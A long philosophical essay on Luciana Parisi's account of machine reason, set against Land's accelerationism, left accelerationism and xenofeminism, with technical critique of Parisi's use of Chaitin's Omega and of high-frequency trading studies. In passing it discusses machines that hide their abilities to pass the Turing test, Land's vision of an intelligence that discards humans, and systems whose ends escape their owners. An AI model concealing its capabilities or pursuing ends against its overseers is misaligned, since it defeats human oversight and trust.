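# Luciana Parisi and accelerationism, xenofeminism and rationalist inhumanism

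## Parisi's account of machine reason

Luciana Parisi, a philosopher of technology and professor of literature at Duke University, argues that computation is a mode of thought in its own right, with a logic alien to human purposes, and that neither capitalism nor its critics fully control where that logic leads. Many philosophical critics of computing hold nearly the opposite view, that computers reduce thinking to rule-following that serves the computers' owners.

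Four other positions are close to Parisi's. Accelerationism, which the British philosopher Nick Land did most to launch, holds that people should intensify the technological and social forces that capitalism releases, not resist them. The left accelerationism of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams would free technology from capitalism and redirect it to collective ends. Xenofeminism, which the collective Laboria Cuboniks set out in a manifesto, embraces technology and alienation, rejects appeals to nature and seeks the abolition of gender. Reza Negarestani's inhumanism holds that a commitment to human reason requires continually revising what it is to be human. All five positions treat alienation as something to use, but they differ over who or what should set the ends. The value of Parisi's account of machine reason depends on its answer to that question.

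### Warwick, the CCRU and the books

Parisi took a doctorate at the University of Warwick in 1999. The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) had formed there in 1995 around Land and Sadie Plant, a theorist of women and digital technology. Its members mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, jungle music and eventually the occult, and self-published most of their work in small magazines. Plant soon left her post, and Land became the group's leading figure. The university came to deny any connection with the group, which continued from a flat in Leamington Spa until its activity faded out in the early 2000s. Mark Fisher, another member, said that nobody had ever formally constituted or disbanded it.

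What counts as membership in the CCRU is slightly unclear, but Parisi's connection to it is well established. Duke University's staff profile *Luciana Parisi* lists Parisi as a past member, and thealit's shorter note *Luciana Parisi* mentions extensive work with the unit on media culture and cybernetics, the science of control and feedback. Some of these ties lasted, and Monoskop's bibliography *Luciana Parisi* includes three pieces that Parisi wrote with Steve Goodman, the CCRU member better known as the musician Kode9, the latest from 2021. These connections do not make Parisi a follower of Land.

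Parisi taught at Goldsmiths in London from 2005 to 2019, according to Duke University's records, and became a professor at Duke in 2020. Parisi's first book, *Abstract Sex* (2004), deals with biotechnology and bacteria, and argues against taking sexual reproduction as the model for sex in general. *Contagious Architecture* (2013) is about the algorithms that architects and interaction designers use, which Parisi treats as a way of thinking that does not fit the usual models of human cognition. Parisi then wrote several essays on automated reasoning, including "Automated Thinking and the Limits of Reason" (2016) and "Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality" (2019). More recent titles in Duke's list of publications concern colonialism and race as well as computation. A third book, *Automating Philosophy*, is forthcoming.

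In early 2019 the philosophy journal *Angelaki* published a special issue called "Alien Vectors: Accelerationism, Xenofeminism, Inhumanism", which included Parisi's essay "Xeno-Patterning". The editors, James Trafford and Pete Wolfendale, saw all three currents as embracing alienation as a positive force. By accelerationism they meant the left version, not Land's. They did not count Parisi as a founder of any of the three. Trafford and Wolfendale (2020) reissued the papers as a book, *Alien Vectors*, and put Parisi's in the part on posthumanism, next to the xenofeminist Helen Hester's, and Alex Williams's in the part on politics. The grouping is evidence that the contributors shared a conversation, but not that they agreed.

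### The charge against computation

Parisi wants to displace a view that goes back to the Frankfurt School, the German social theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. They criticized instrumental reason, which only finds means to ends already given. A planner who asks how to move the most freight per hour, but never whether the freight should move at all, reasons instrumentally. In *How many angels can dance on the head of a pin?*, Lushetich (2021) extends this criticism to algorithms, arguing that calculation cut off from bodies and particular situations has totalitarian tendencies, and that whoever automates it also automates power.

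Parisi (2015), in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, responds to two more recent versions. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argues that technocapital (capitalism and its technology seen as one system) reduces desire and knowledge to probabilities in a language of zeros and ones. The sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato argues that automated credit reports and databases turn everyone into a debtor, even people who own nothing. Parisi accepts much of this, agreeing that interactive systems, which adapt to their users and surroundings, have helped capital to measure and steer people. But Parisi denies that automation must always work this way. Parisi opens the essay with high-frequency trading, where algorithms deal with one another faster than any human can follow, and asks whether critics can still clearly separate critical thought from mechanical operation.

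Parisi's answer draws on mathematical logic. David Hilbert had hoped for a finite set of axioms from which a mechanical procedure could derive every mathematical truth. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no such set exists even for arithmetic. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, Chaitin (2006) explains that Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every proof, so that "x is a proof of y" became a statement about numbers. Gödel then constructed an arithmetical statement that amounts to "I am unprovable". If the axioms proved this statement, they would prove a falsehood, so if they prove only truths, the statement is true but has no proof.

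Five years later, Alan Turing reached a similar limit by studying machines. He proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Incompleteness follows, because if some finite set of axioms settled every halting question, one could check all possible proofs in order until one gave the answer, and Turing had shown that no such procedure exists. Chaitin adds in *How real are real numbers?* that incompleteness follows from uncomputability, but not the reverse.

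Parisi concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no finite set of rules can fix the state of things in advance. The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns formal systems strong enough for arithmetic, and many finite rule sets, such as those of noughts and crosses, do fix every possible outcome in advance. Her conclusion is nearly right for programs in general, though, because often the only known way to find out whether a program halts is to run it and wait.

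Parisi's argument depends on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In Turing, as Parisi reads the history, computation stops where the incomputable begins, whereas Chaitin finds the incomputable within computation itself. According to Parisi, Chaitin showed that in every computation "the output is always greater than the input", because processing adds patternless data to the initial instructions, and these additions tend to outgrow the programmed rules and take over. Randomness would then be a condition of computation, not a fault in it. Rules that always contain randomness stay open to revision, and a system of such rules can come to change its original ends. Parisi calls the result "a new alien mode of thought". Lushetich traces the word "alien" to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that any other intelligence must be alien to the human domain. Parisi's alien reason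 is a stronger idea, since it has its own ends, which are not those of organic thought. If such reason exists, the Frankfurt charge fails against it, because reasoning that can revise its ends is not merely instrumental.

### What Omega is

Chaitin's evidence for randomness in mathematics is a number, Omega, which is well defined and which no algorithm can compute. Omega is the probability that a computer halts when coin tosses supply its program. Fix a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and let its programs be prefix-free: no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. Then

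Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that halts,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A ten-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 1,024, and it contributes that much to the sum if it halts. The prefix-free condition keeps the total below 1. Without it, the programs of each length could contribute up to 1 between them, and the sum could grow for ever.

Suppose a machine has three valid programs, 0, 10 and 110, and halts on the first and the last. Its halting probability is 1/2 + 1/8, which is 0.101 in binary. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and no procedure can decide for every one whether it halts. Barmpalias (2017) points out in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* that different universal machines have different Omegas, so the name covers a family of numbers with the same key properties.

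A computer can approximate Omega by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts. The running total rises towards Omega and never passes it, but nobody can compute how close it has come.

Suppose someone had the first n bits of Omega. These bits give a number, Ω_n, that is less than Ω by under 2^(−n). After some finite time, the running total passes Ω_n. If a program of n bits or fewer were still running then and halted later, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. That is impossible, so the program never halts. The first n bits of Omega therefore determine which programs up to n bits long halt, and a small number of bits can answer many mathematical questions. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis halts only if there is one. Barmpalias cites a calculation by Cristian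 Calude and colleagues that, for one particular machine, the first 7,780 bits contain the answer.

The same procedure explains why no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits of Omega. If a program q prints them, a routine attached to q can use them to find every halting program of up to n bits, collect the outputs, and print the first string missing from the collection. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so q and the routine together must be longer than n bits. The routine's length c does not depend on n, so q must have at least n − c bits, which is the inequality Chaitin states.

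Proof is no better than calculation at determining Omega, because establishing N of its bits takes axioms that contain about N bits of information. Chaitin concluded that mathematicians should behave more like physicists and adopt new axioms because they are useful. In that picture, mathematicians, rather than the computation itself, revise the axioms.

### Does computing create randomness?

Omega is a fixed number whose digits are random. Parisi's argument needs an account of what happens to data while an ordinary program runs, and Omega's definition doesn't provide one. Parisi writes of computation that "the more it calculates, the more randomness (patternless information) it creates", which is false by Chaitin's measure.

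The measure is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. If a program p prints a string, the string's complexity is at most |p| plus a constant, because p is itself a description of the string. For example, a program of a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, can print a billion digits of pi, whereas a billion random decimal digits would take about 3.3 billion bits to specify. The digits of pi contain almost no algorithmic information that was not in the program.

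Chaitin defines a string as random when no program substantially shorter than the string can print it. So when a program's output is much longer than the program and its input together, the output is by definition not random. Parisi takes the growth of output as a sign of randomness, but in this theory it is a sign of the opposite. Output also isn't always longer than input. A program can read a billion bits and print a single bit that reports whether the number of ones was even. The letter Omega stands for the probability of halting, which lies between 0 and 1, but Parisi explains it as the probability that the number is infinite.

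Other theorems rule out the obvious ways around this limit. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) contain a proof that no deterministic algorithm can increase the information one object carries about another by more than a constant, and that this still holds with overwhelming probability if the algorithm can toss coins. *Differential information theory* (2021) gives Parisi's account slightly more support. After a deterministic program halts, the complexity of its output is at most one bit higher than at the start, but along the way it can pass through states more complex than either. For example, a program that writes out a very long row of ones is simple, and so is the finished row, but if the program is stopped at an arbitrary moment, the length so far may be hard to describe. This temporary increase is small. For a program that runs in at most x^c steps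 on an input of length x, it is at most c·log₂x bits, or about 60 bits when the input is a million bits long and c = 3.

Most published criticism in this area concerns Chaitin. Barmpalias notes complaints about Chaitin's philosophical reading of incompleteness and his partial view of the field and its other contributors. The objection to Parisi is separate and comes from comparing her 2015 essay with the definitions it relies on.

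### What can be saved

One reply is that programs that learn take in text, prices, images and the behaviour of users, which bring in information that was never in the code. This is true, and it means the pi example is not a good picture of machine learning. But the reply is awkward for Parisi, who in the 2015 essay looks for a dynamism internal to computation and distinguishes this thesis from the interactive paradigm, in which novelty comes from the environment. If all the new information comes from outside, the critics Parisi opposes can accept this reply without changing their minds.

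A better reply stays within computation. The classical theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and no such observer exists. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that computation does create information for observers with limited computing power. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence. If the generator is good, no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell its output from coin tosses without the seed, even though the sequence is hardly random by Chaitin's measure.

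Finzi and colleagues also want to measure structure separately from noise. They call what a limited observer can learn from data "epiplexity". Their most telling example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to describe, and used no human games. It still learned a great deal, ending up with a large network that plays better than any person.

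This supports a version of Parisi's claim. Running rules can produce patterns that nobody, including the people who wrote the rules, could have extracted beforehand. But this version doesn't depend on Omega, because everything in AlphaZero and in a pseudorandom generator is computable. Their results are new because they are hard to compute, which is different from being incomputable.

One can also read the 2015 essay as philosophy rather than as a theorem about bits. Parisi invites this reading by describing the thoughts in it as still in an early phase and Chaitin's idea as speculatively productive. Read this way, the essay claims that nobody can foresee the results of a computation from its premises without carrying it out. Turing's proof gives real support to that claim. The further conclusion that the rules can revise their ends needs a separate argument, because a program can be unpredictable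 without ever changing its rules.

### From deduction to abduction

In the later essays Parisi looks for that argument in the kinds of inference that machines carry out, using the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If a cracked pipe wets the kitchen floor and this pipe is cracked, then the floor will be wet. Induction infers a rule from cases. If the floor was wet after each of the last ten frosts, we conclude that frost brings a wet floor. Abduction infers a possible explanation from a puzzling fact. If the floor is wet this morning and a cracked pipe would explain it, then perhaps the pipe has cracked.

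Of deduction, induction and abduction, only abduction introduces something that is neither in the observations nor a consequence of them. It is also the least secure, since a different guess could explain the same observations just as well. Parisi sees this insecurity as an advantage. Reasoning that begins with a guess has to keep testing and revising, so its rules emerge from the process rather than being fixed at the start. In Parisi's account, machine learning has begun to work this way by forming hypotheses where information is missing. Parisi connects this to instrumentality, the logic that tools develop through use, which can produce new ends, whereas instrumental reason only serves existing ones.

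The complexity theorems don't rule out a program that revises its own rules. They limit how much algorithmic information a closed program can generate, and a program can rewrite its rules many times without exceeding that limit. So the case for revisable rules still stands, even though the argument from randomness fails. The case for revisable ends is weaker. Someone tracing a leak who stops suspecting a cracked pipe and looks behind the washing machine has changed a hypothesis but still wants a dry floor. AlphaZero changed its whole way of playing, but its objective was still to win. Parisi was cautious in 2019, writing that it still seemed premature to conclude that machines can know and change their own rules.

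## Land, the left accelerationists and Parisi on technology and capital

If machines learn to revise their own ends, something must still determine which of the new ends last. Land thinks capital does, and he sees a machine that thinks for itself as capital becoming more independent of people. Srnicek and Williams want people to decide through planning. Parisi's account does not fit either view well.

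### Land's case

Land's argument starts from cybernetics. A thermostat works by negative feedback. When the room drifts from the set temperature, the heating corrects the drift. In positive feedback, each change causes a bigger one in the same direction. A deviation of 8 shrinks to 1 after three rounds if each round halves it, but grows to 27 if each round multiplies it by one and a half.

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes modern history as a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry. Sales pay for machines, and the machines make more to sell. He writes that the loop has no goal apart from its own growth, that nobody has to benefit from it, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

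The vocabulary comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used "deterritorialization" for the escape from any fixed state. In 1972 they asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or go further with it, and suggested going further. Williams (2013) points out in *Escape Velocities* that they also advised caution, which Land dropped. Land also finds a precedent in Marx, who said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. But Land expects no separate revolution, because he thinks capitalism already destroys and replaces its own forms more thoroughly than any revolutionary could.

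In Land's writing of the 1990s, as Williams summarizes it, this process is also an intelligence that assembles itself from the remains of earlier societies and can eventually discard human beings as a drag on its progress. One possible argument for calling it an intelligence is that market prices combine information no single trader has, firms that misjudge go bankrupt, and methods that work spread to other firms. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems and get better at solving them, it may not require a brain, or anyone who understands the solutions.

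Land sees politics as a brake on change. In his account, regulation and welfare act as negative feedback, holding society near a state that somebody has chosen. He finds this unwelcome and also thinks it is failing. As change speeds up, institutions have less time to deliberate, so they reach their decisions after the situation has moved on. Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, notes that Land, in his later work, gives up even the prospect of a non-capitalist future and treats the state as the most obvious obstacle to capital's momentum.

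Land's readership has changed since Warwick. e-flux's *Notes on Blacceleration* describes Land as a leading thinker of neoreaction, a right-wing movement that rejects democracy. Technologists have also taken Land up, and in 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen is optimistic about what technology will do for people, but Land's argument doesn't support that optimism because it treats people as a temporary host with no claim to the benefits. Theorists still return to the early work. A 2025 essay in Triple Ampersand discusses "Machinic Desire", from 1993, and the "Human Security System", Land's name for people's resistance to whatever comes from outside.

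### The left accelerationists' case

Srnicek and Williams published their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* in 2013. It opens with climate breakdown, which they think is too large a problem for the political institutions of the age of nation states. Their main argument, as Cunningham shows, comes from Marx's 1859 preface, which argues that the relations of ownership that once helped production grow eventually start to hold it back. Srnicek and Williams think capitalism has reached that stage and now directs technology to narrow and often fruitless ends. They want to keep the existing infrastructure and have it "repurposed towards common ends". They don't want to make life worse so that people will revolt, although accelerationism is often misread that way.

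Williams explains in *Escape Velocities* that this required a break with Land, partly because Land's forecast had not come true. Deregulation under Thatcher and Reagan came with a revival of Victorian family values, and by 2013 the best people could hope for was slightly better consumer gadgets. Williams concludes that capital alone will not produce a new kind of society.

Williams also objects to Land's idea of freedom. Land wants capital to be free from human interference, while Williams wants people to be able to set rules for themselves and act on them, which takes knowledge and institutions as well as the absence of obstacles. This objection underlies Williams's charge that Land confuses speed with acceleration. In physics, a car that turns a corner at constant speed is accelerating because its direction changes. Williams similarly argues that capitalism moves fast but never changes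 course. In 2013 io9's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind* reported on a new transatlantic cable that could save traders about five milliseconds, which by Williams's standard would make trading faster without changing capitalism's course.

Another objection is that if thinking is just one more process in the world, like erosion or trade, then no thought is correct or mistaken. Land's own theory could then excite readers, but he couldn't claim it was true. I think this objection is serious because Land does offer arguments and expects them to persuade.

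Williams's technical objection is weaker. Following the philosopher of science Giuseppe Longo, Williams argues that computers proceed in discrete steps and round numbers off, while natural processes are continuous. In some systems, rounding errors double at every step, so a number stored to 53 binary digits is useless after about 53 steps. But this limits prediction, and Land's loop only has to grow, which it can do without accurate forecasts, just as a firm can make money for years without being able to forecast the weather. Planners need forecasts most, so the objection is a bigger problem for the left than for Land.

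Williams's partial answer is to give up on complete prediction. Planners would use models to map possible outcomes, then intervene, see what happened and adjust. Williams calls this *mêtis*, a Greek word for a cunning skill that works with its material. The favourite example is Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. Telex machines in factories across the country sent figures to one mainframe computer in the capital, where programs looked for signs of trouble in production. Beer's team also built a simulator of the economy and a control room where officials could meet to make decisions. The coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether it could run an economy for long.

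The manifesto also proposes a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the network of free-market intellectuals who prepared the ground for neoliberalism. Cunningham finds these proposals surprisingly sensible after the rhetoric of speed, and thinks the manifesto's important word is "repurposing" rather than "acceleration". But Cunningham objects that Srnicek and Williams never make clear who is supposed to do the repurposing.

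### One thing or two?

Land replies that the left's distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial". He argues that anything that can consistently feed acceleration is capital "by essence", so left accelerationism can never gain serious momentum.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because it depends on what "capital" means. If it means private ownership, wage labour and production for profit, then Land is making a historical claim, and the Soviet and American space programmes are difficult cases for it. States ran them, and Williams counts them among the great advances of the twentieth century. If "capital" means whatever drives acceleration, then Land is right by definition, but a planned economy that accelerated would also count as capital, and Srnicek and Williams would have to change only their terminology. Land's best reply is to stress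 the word "consistently" and argue that planned growth always stalls, because planning is a form of control and control damps feedback. That may be true, but it is a prediction, and a definition of capital can't establish it.

The left accelerationists' position also has a weakness. Cunningham accepts that a socialist society would have to take over existing technology, but doubts that anyone can separate it cleanly from capitalism, since the pursuit of profit shaped the systems of finance and logistics from the start. A warehouse network that a company designed to keep wages low will not become neutral when its owner changes. *Critique of Accelerationism* describes a broader objection from the Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi, who holds that acceleration itself only increases the power of capital. Berardi agrees with Land that acceleration strengthens capital but draws the opposite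 conclusion, recommending ironic detachment and aesthetic cultivation.

Both objections show that separating technology from capital would take considerable redesign as well as a change of ownership, but neither shows that technology is capital.

### Parisi among the accelerationists

Parisi entered this dispute in 2014, when Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian included Parisi's essay *Automated Architecture* in *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*. They built the book around the 2013 manifesto and a long prehistory for it, starting with Marx. *Automated Architecture* starts from a change in design over forty years. Computers that once controlled machines for particular tasks now run live simulations and models that designers can adjust directly, so designers have begun to think in terms of physical forces and pressures, and of matter as continuously varying.

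Reviewers did not treat the collection as the work of a single school. ArtReview's *#Accelerate* (2014) called it an "engaging, eccentric anthology of feral philosophy". Cunningham says the editors present Parisi as a fellow traveller, alongside Ray Brassier, Negarestani and others. The book also contains a late text by Land, so a writer's inclusion is poor evidence of allegiance to anyone.

The manifesto refers vaguely to high-frequency trading and to using its technology and mathematics outside finance. Cunningham recommends Parisi's essay as a more developed version of this idea, which places Parisi close to Srnicek and Williams. In the 2015 essay on instrumental reason, however, Parisi asks whether trading algorithms already think in a way that escapes their owners, and proposes no new use for them.

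The 2015 essay contradicts Williams on computing. Parisi cites Longo as an example of critics who still equate computation with Turing's discrete machine and a clockwork universe, and replies that incomputable data are now central to computation. This reply has the same problems as Parisi's use of Omega in general, but it means that Parisi could not have accepted Williams's technical argument against Land.

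### The trading study

Parisi's evidence about trading comes from "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time", a study by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in September 2013. Parisi misidentifies the journal as *Nature* in the text of the essay but gives it correctly in the list of references.

Johnson's team searched price records for very fast crashes and spikes. To count, a price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. io9 reports 18,520 such events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across all the stocks. They became much more frequent at durations too short for a human to react. Johnson's explanation is that only programs are active on that timescale, and that many of them follow similar simple rules and crowd into the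 same trades.

Johnson's team also saw more of these events before the 2008 crash, which Johnson thought strongly suggested a connection. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) adds that market volatility seemed to increase with the cumulative number of events. This is weak evidence because a cumulative count never falls, so it will correlate with anything else that rose over the same years.

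Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found 5,529 such events in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. A big order uses up the best offers on the market and moves on to worse ones, so it can set off a run of trades by itself. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single order, which a person could have placed, moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. The events were also much more common where offers were sparse. In 2008 Goldman Sachs had 124, while Apple, with its densely filled order book, had nine.

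Braun and colleagues had timestamps accurate only to the second. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much finer ones for 100 heavily traded stocks per year, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest jumps came with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a momentary shortage of offers is the main cause and that interactions among algorithms do not appear to be responsible, though they don't exclude other mechanisms. US trading records don't mark algorithmic orders, so the question is still somewhat open.

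Even if Johnson's explanation is right, it would not help Parisi much. Johnson told io9 that "algorithms are ultimately deterministic" and that they may simply be betting that the next price movement will continue the last few. This explanation involves crude rules interacting badly, not incomputability or new ends. Price records could not reveal new ends anyway, because a program that had rewritten its own goals could leave exactly the same trace as one that blindly followed the trend.

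Parisi says that the essay is not an analysis of finance, and uses the trading study as a point of departure. That is a reasonable defence of the opening pages, but Parisi returns to trading at the end, as a case where it is "hard to dismiss the possibility" that automated thought has exceeded representation. The study documents that machines act faster than people can follow, but people can still work out afterwards what happened, as the physicists have been doing.

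### Intelligence without a purpose

Parisi writes of "a purposeless and impersonal mode of thought" that neither technocapital nor its critics can contain. Land writes of capital that "its only purpose is itself". The two descriptions sound very alike, and both writers draw on Deleuze and Guattari. The 2015 essay mentions neither Land nor Srnicek and Williams, so the distance between Parisi and Land must be inferred from their arguments. Parisi does use the phrase "acceleration of cybernetic capital" in Technosphere Magazine's *Instrumentality or the Time of Inhuman Thinking*, but in a passage about the critical posthumanist hope of turning the instrument into something open and unpredictable.

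Land's process has one constant direction, growth, and everything else about it is accidental. Parisi's automated thought, by contrast, has no *final* purpose because its ends keep changing, so it could stop serving accumulation altogether. Parisi also locates the source of change inside computation, whereas Land's account requires only competition between firms.

Competition makes Land's view hard to escape. A trading program might come to seek calm markets rather than profitable ones. It would have revised its end, as Parisi expects, but its owners would switch it off or lose money until they went out of business. A program whose new end happened to be profitable would survive and spread. Even if machines revised their ends constantly, the market would keep mostly the profitable revisions, which is very close to Land's picture.

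Parisi could answer that this selection is loose. Firms judge a system by its overall results and often don't understand how it gets them, so the system could have ends of its own that go unnoticed because they cost the firm little. I find this plausible, and it would be enough to show that capital does not control everything that automated systems do. But it would come nowhere near showing that there is an intelligence capital cannot contain. To show that, Parisi would need an example of a system that kept pursuing an end of its own even when this cost its owners substantial money, and the trading algorithms are not an example of this.

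Parisi's work supports only half of the left accelerationist position. If automated thought is not, in Parisi's phrase, "totalizable by technocapitalism", then technology and capital are distinct. But Srnicek and Williams also need technology to be steerable, and if automated thought escapes its owners' control, it would presumably escape government planners' control too.

It might not escape limits, however. In the flash crash of May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, too fast for anyone to step in. Braun and colleagues recount that some of the trades were cancelled later that day and that regulators afterwards capped price movements over short periods, though they add that regulation has had limited success in reducing such risks. Still, such a cap works without anyone predicting or even understanding what the algorithms will do, and because people set it in advance,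 Land's point about slow institutions doesn't rule it out. Planners could likewise set limits and revise them as results came in, which is roughly what Williams means by *mêtis*. This would keep an unpredictable system from doing certain things. Getting it to pursue common ends, as the manifesto demands, is harder, and the 2015 essay gives no reason to expect that it would.

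## Xenofeminism and feminist readings of automation

Land and the left accelerationists argue over whether people can direct their machines. Feminists had already complicated that argument in the 1990s by asking who counted as "people". Men had long treated women, like machines, as instruments, so women might take a different view of a machine that turned out to have ends of its own.

### Plant and the cyberfeminists

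Sadie Plant of the CCRU developed this idea under the name of cyberfeminism. *Black Circuit* (Ireland, 2017) traces her argument to the French philosopher Luce Irigaray, who held that Western thought treats women, like money and goods, as things that pass between men. Plant put machines in the same position, and joked that Isaac Asimov had taken his three laws of robotics from the marriage vow to "love, honor, and obey".

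Plant also thought that an instrument good at imitation is hard to control. A computer passes the Turing test if its human questioner takes it for a person. Turing saw that perfect arithmetic would give the computer away, so a successful machine would have to hide some of what it could do. Plant thought women who acted as men expected were hiding abilities in much the same way.

Plant's best-known image is in the title of *Zeros + Ones* (1997). In Irigaray's account, if man is the one, woman is whatever lacks what he has. Plant replied that the zero in digital code is "the very possibility of all the ones". This is weak as an argument, because an engineer could swap every 0 and 1 in a computer, change the circuits to match, and get the same results. Plant's comparison of the social positions of women and machines is better, but it doesn't make them allies. A factory can use machines to work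 women harder, and Goh (2019), in *Appropriating the Alien*, notes that Plant wrote about the largely female workforce of the electronics industry in the global South.

Plant clearly influenced Parisi. In the conversation *Feminism* (Fletcher and The Otolith Group, 2018), the artist and CCRU associate Kodwo Eshun summarizes Plant's view that if computation takes control away from man, it may follow ends that neither humans nor capitalism fully determine. Parisi's later thesis about alien reason is very close to this view. Eshun adds that Parisi, Anna Greenspan and Suzanne Livingston all studied with Plant.

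In 1998 Parisi, Greenspan and Livingston wrote "Amphibious Maidens" for the CCRU's magazine. It mixes hormones and menstruation with the goddess Kali and with Lilith, Adam's first wife in Jewish legend, who left rather than lie beneath him. They write that a woman's body produces an egg, "but not necessarily to reproduce". Ireland reads the egg as camouflage that lets the body appear to serve the male family line while following a cyclical time of its own. The text is closer to fiction than to physiology, but it contains an argument that Parisi would later make about machines, that the function something serves doesn't determine what else it can do.

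### The manifesto's case

The six members of Laboria Cuboniks met in Berlin in 2014, at a conference on rationalism that Wolfendale and Negarestani had organized. In *New Vectors from Xenofeminism*, they recall being tired of hearing that an interest in mathematics and science was unfeminine. Their name is an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians. Ireland was one of the six, so her account of Plant also describes xenofeminism's intellectual origins. Goh attended the launch of the group's manifesto in Berlin in May 2015 and remembers its last line, "If nature is unjust, change nature!", resounding in the room.

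In *Xenofeminism*, Laboria Cuboniks use "alienation" to mean roughly a distance from whatever seems natural or given. They argue that everyone already lives at this distance and that there is no earlier state of wholeness to go back to. They also think the distance is useful, since people can't redesign an arrangement they don't notice. Climate change is one of their later examples. People feel particular floods and heatwaves, but they need abstract thought to understand the climate as a whole and act on it.

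Laboria Cuboniks's attack on nature combines two claims. One is that nothing is supernatural, so science can study everything and technology can in principle alter it. The other is that natural facts don't determine what ought to be. Short-sightedness is natural, for example, but that isn't a reason to ban glasses. They apply the same reasoning to the defence that gay and trans people are "born this way". They call it "a defensive concession at best", because it seems to justify people's freedom by appealing to nature. Somebody who had chosen to live differently would deserve the same freedom.

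Laboria Cuboniks defend reason in a similar way. Because men have dominated science, some feminists have concluded that rationality itself is patriarchal. Laboria Cuboniks reply that rejecting reason leaves a powerful tool to the people who already control it. If scientific claims are supposed to hold for everyone but only some people can take part in science, then science fails by its own standard, and feminists can criticize it on those grounds.

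Laboria Cuboniks are more cautious about technology than their tone suggests. Online pharmacies helped people get hormones without the approval of medical gatekeepers, but the manifesto adds that replacing bureaucrats with the market is not in itself a victory. Laboria Cuboniks would prefer free and open-source medicine, and they mention telemedical abortion clinics and forums for people who manage their own hormone treatment. They also want homes with shared laboratories and communal facilities, so that raising children outside a nuclear family no longer means either leaving the economy or carrying its burdens alone. They at least partly answer Cunningham's question of who would do the repurposing, since they give women, queer people and the gender non-conforming a leading part in deciding what technology is for.

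Parisi was close to this milieu. Aesthetic Management's *Xeno-Architecture on Archinect* (2017) lists Parisi among the participants in a collective project on "xeno-architecture". That year Parisi also wrote about the manifesto in "Automate Sex: Xenofeminism, Hyperstition and Alienation". Prokopenko's *Superior Forms of Corruption* quotes Parisi's advice to read the manifesto as hyperstition, the CCRU's word for a fiction that helps make itself real. Parisi therefore treats the manifesto as "a thought experiment or an enabler of the future" rather than a declaration of intent.

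Reading the text as a thought experiment fits its invitation to others to modify it like open-source software, and answers the objection that it is impractical. But this reading doesn't fit the passages on hormones and housing, which are plainly recommendations for action.

Prokopenko also quotes a 2016 interview in which Parisi goes further than the manifesto does on reason. Parisi says that feminists cannot simply take reason back, because machines have since changed it and because patriarchy and colonialism ruled in its name. For Parisi, its legacy must be "debunked and reconstructed, and not just adopted".

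### Lilith as an instrument

The same year, in *The Incomputable and Instrumental Possibility*, Majaca and Parisi (2016) tried to show what such a reconstruction would involve. They start with Octavia Butler's science-fiction trilogy *Lilith's Brood*. Parisi had been reading Butler for years, and Eshun counts eight epigraphs from the novels in *Abstract Sex*.

Centuries after a nuclear war has nearly wiped out humanity, an African-American woman called Lilith Iyapo wakes in a cell. The Oankali, aliens who travel in search of new genes, have taken her and other survivors and repaired the Earth. The humans must combine their DNA with the Oankali's third sex to produce a new species without humanity's self-destructive and hierarchical tendencies, and Lilith is to be its mother.

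The Oankali use Lilith as a means. In Majaca and Parisi's reading, she accepts that she is an instrument, learns from inside how that role works, and uses it to begin something she could not have imagined beforehand, rather than refusing or obeying without further thought. Her usefulness also gives her power, because a person's refusal matters only if others need her cooperation. Majaca and Parisi then ask whether a machine, like Lilith, might have "ends" of its own.

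The example does not settle that question. Lilith had wishes and a life before the Oankali found her, so her story shows that using someone as an instrument does not remove her ends and, at most, that it can change them. Parisi needs it to show that use can produce ends in something that had none.

Majaca and Parisi also write that Lilith "embraces her abduction", which makes the bargain sound freer than it is, since she remains a captive however well she reasons. Eshun quotes the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who writes that the aliens "coerce surviving humans into intimate fusion with them". Goh stresses the pain and conflict in the novels and connects them with the lives of African-American women under slavery.

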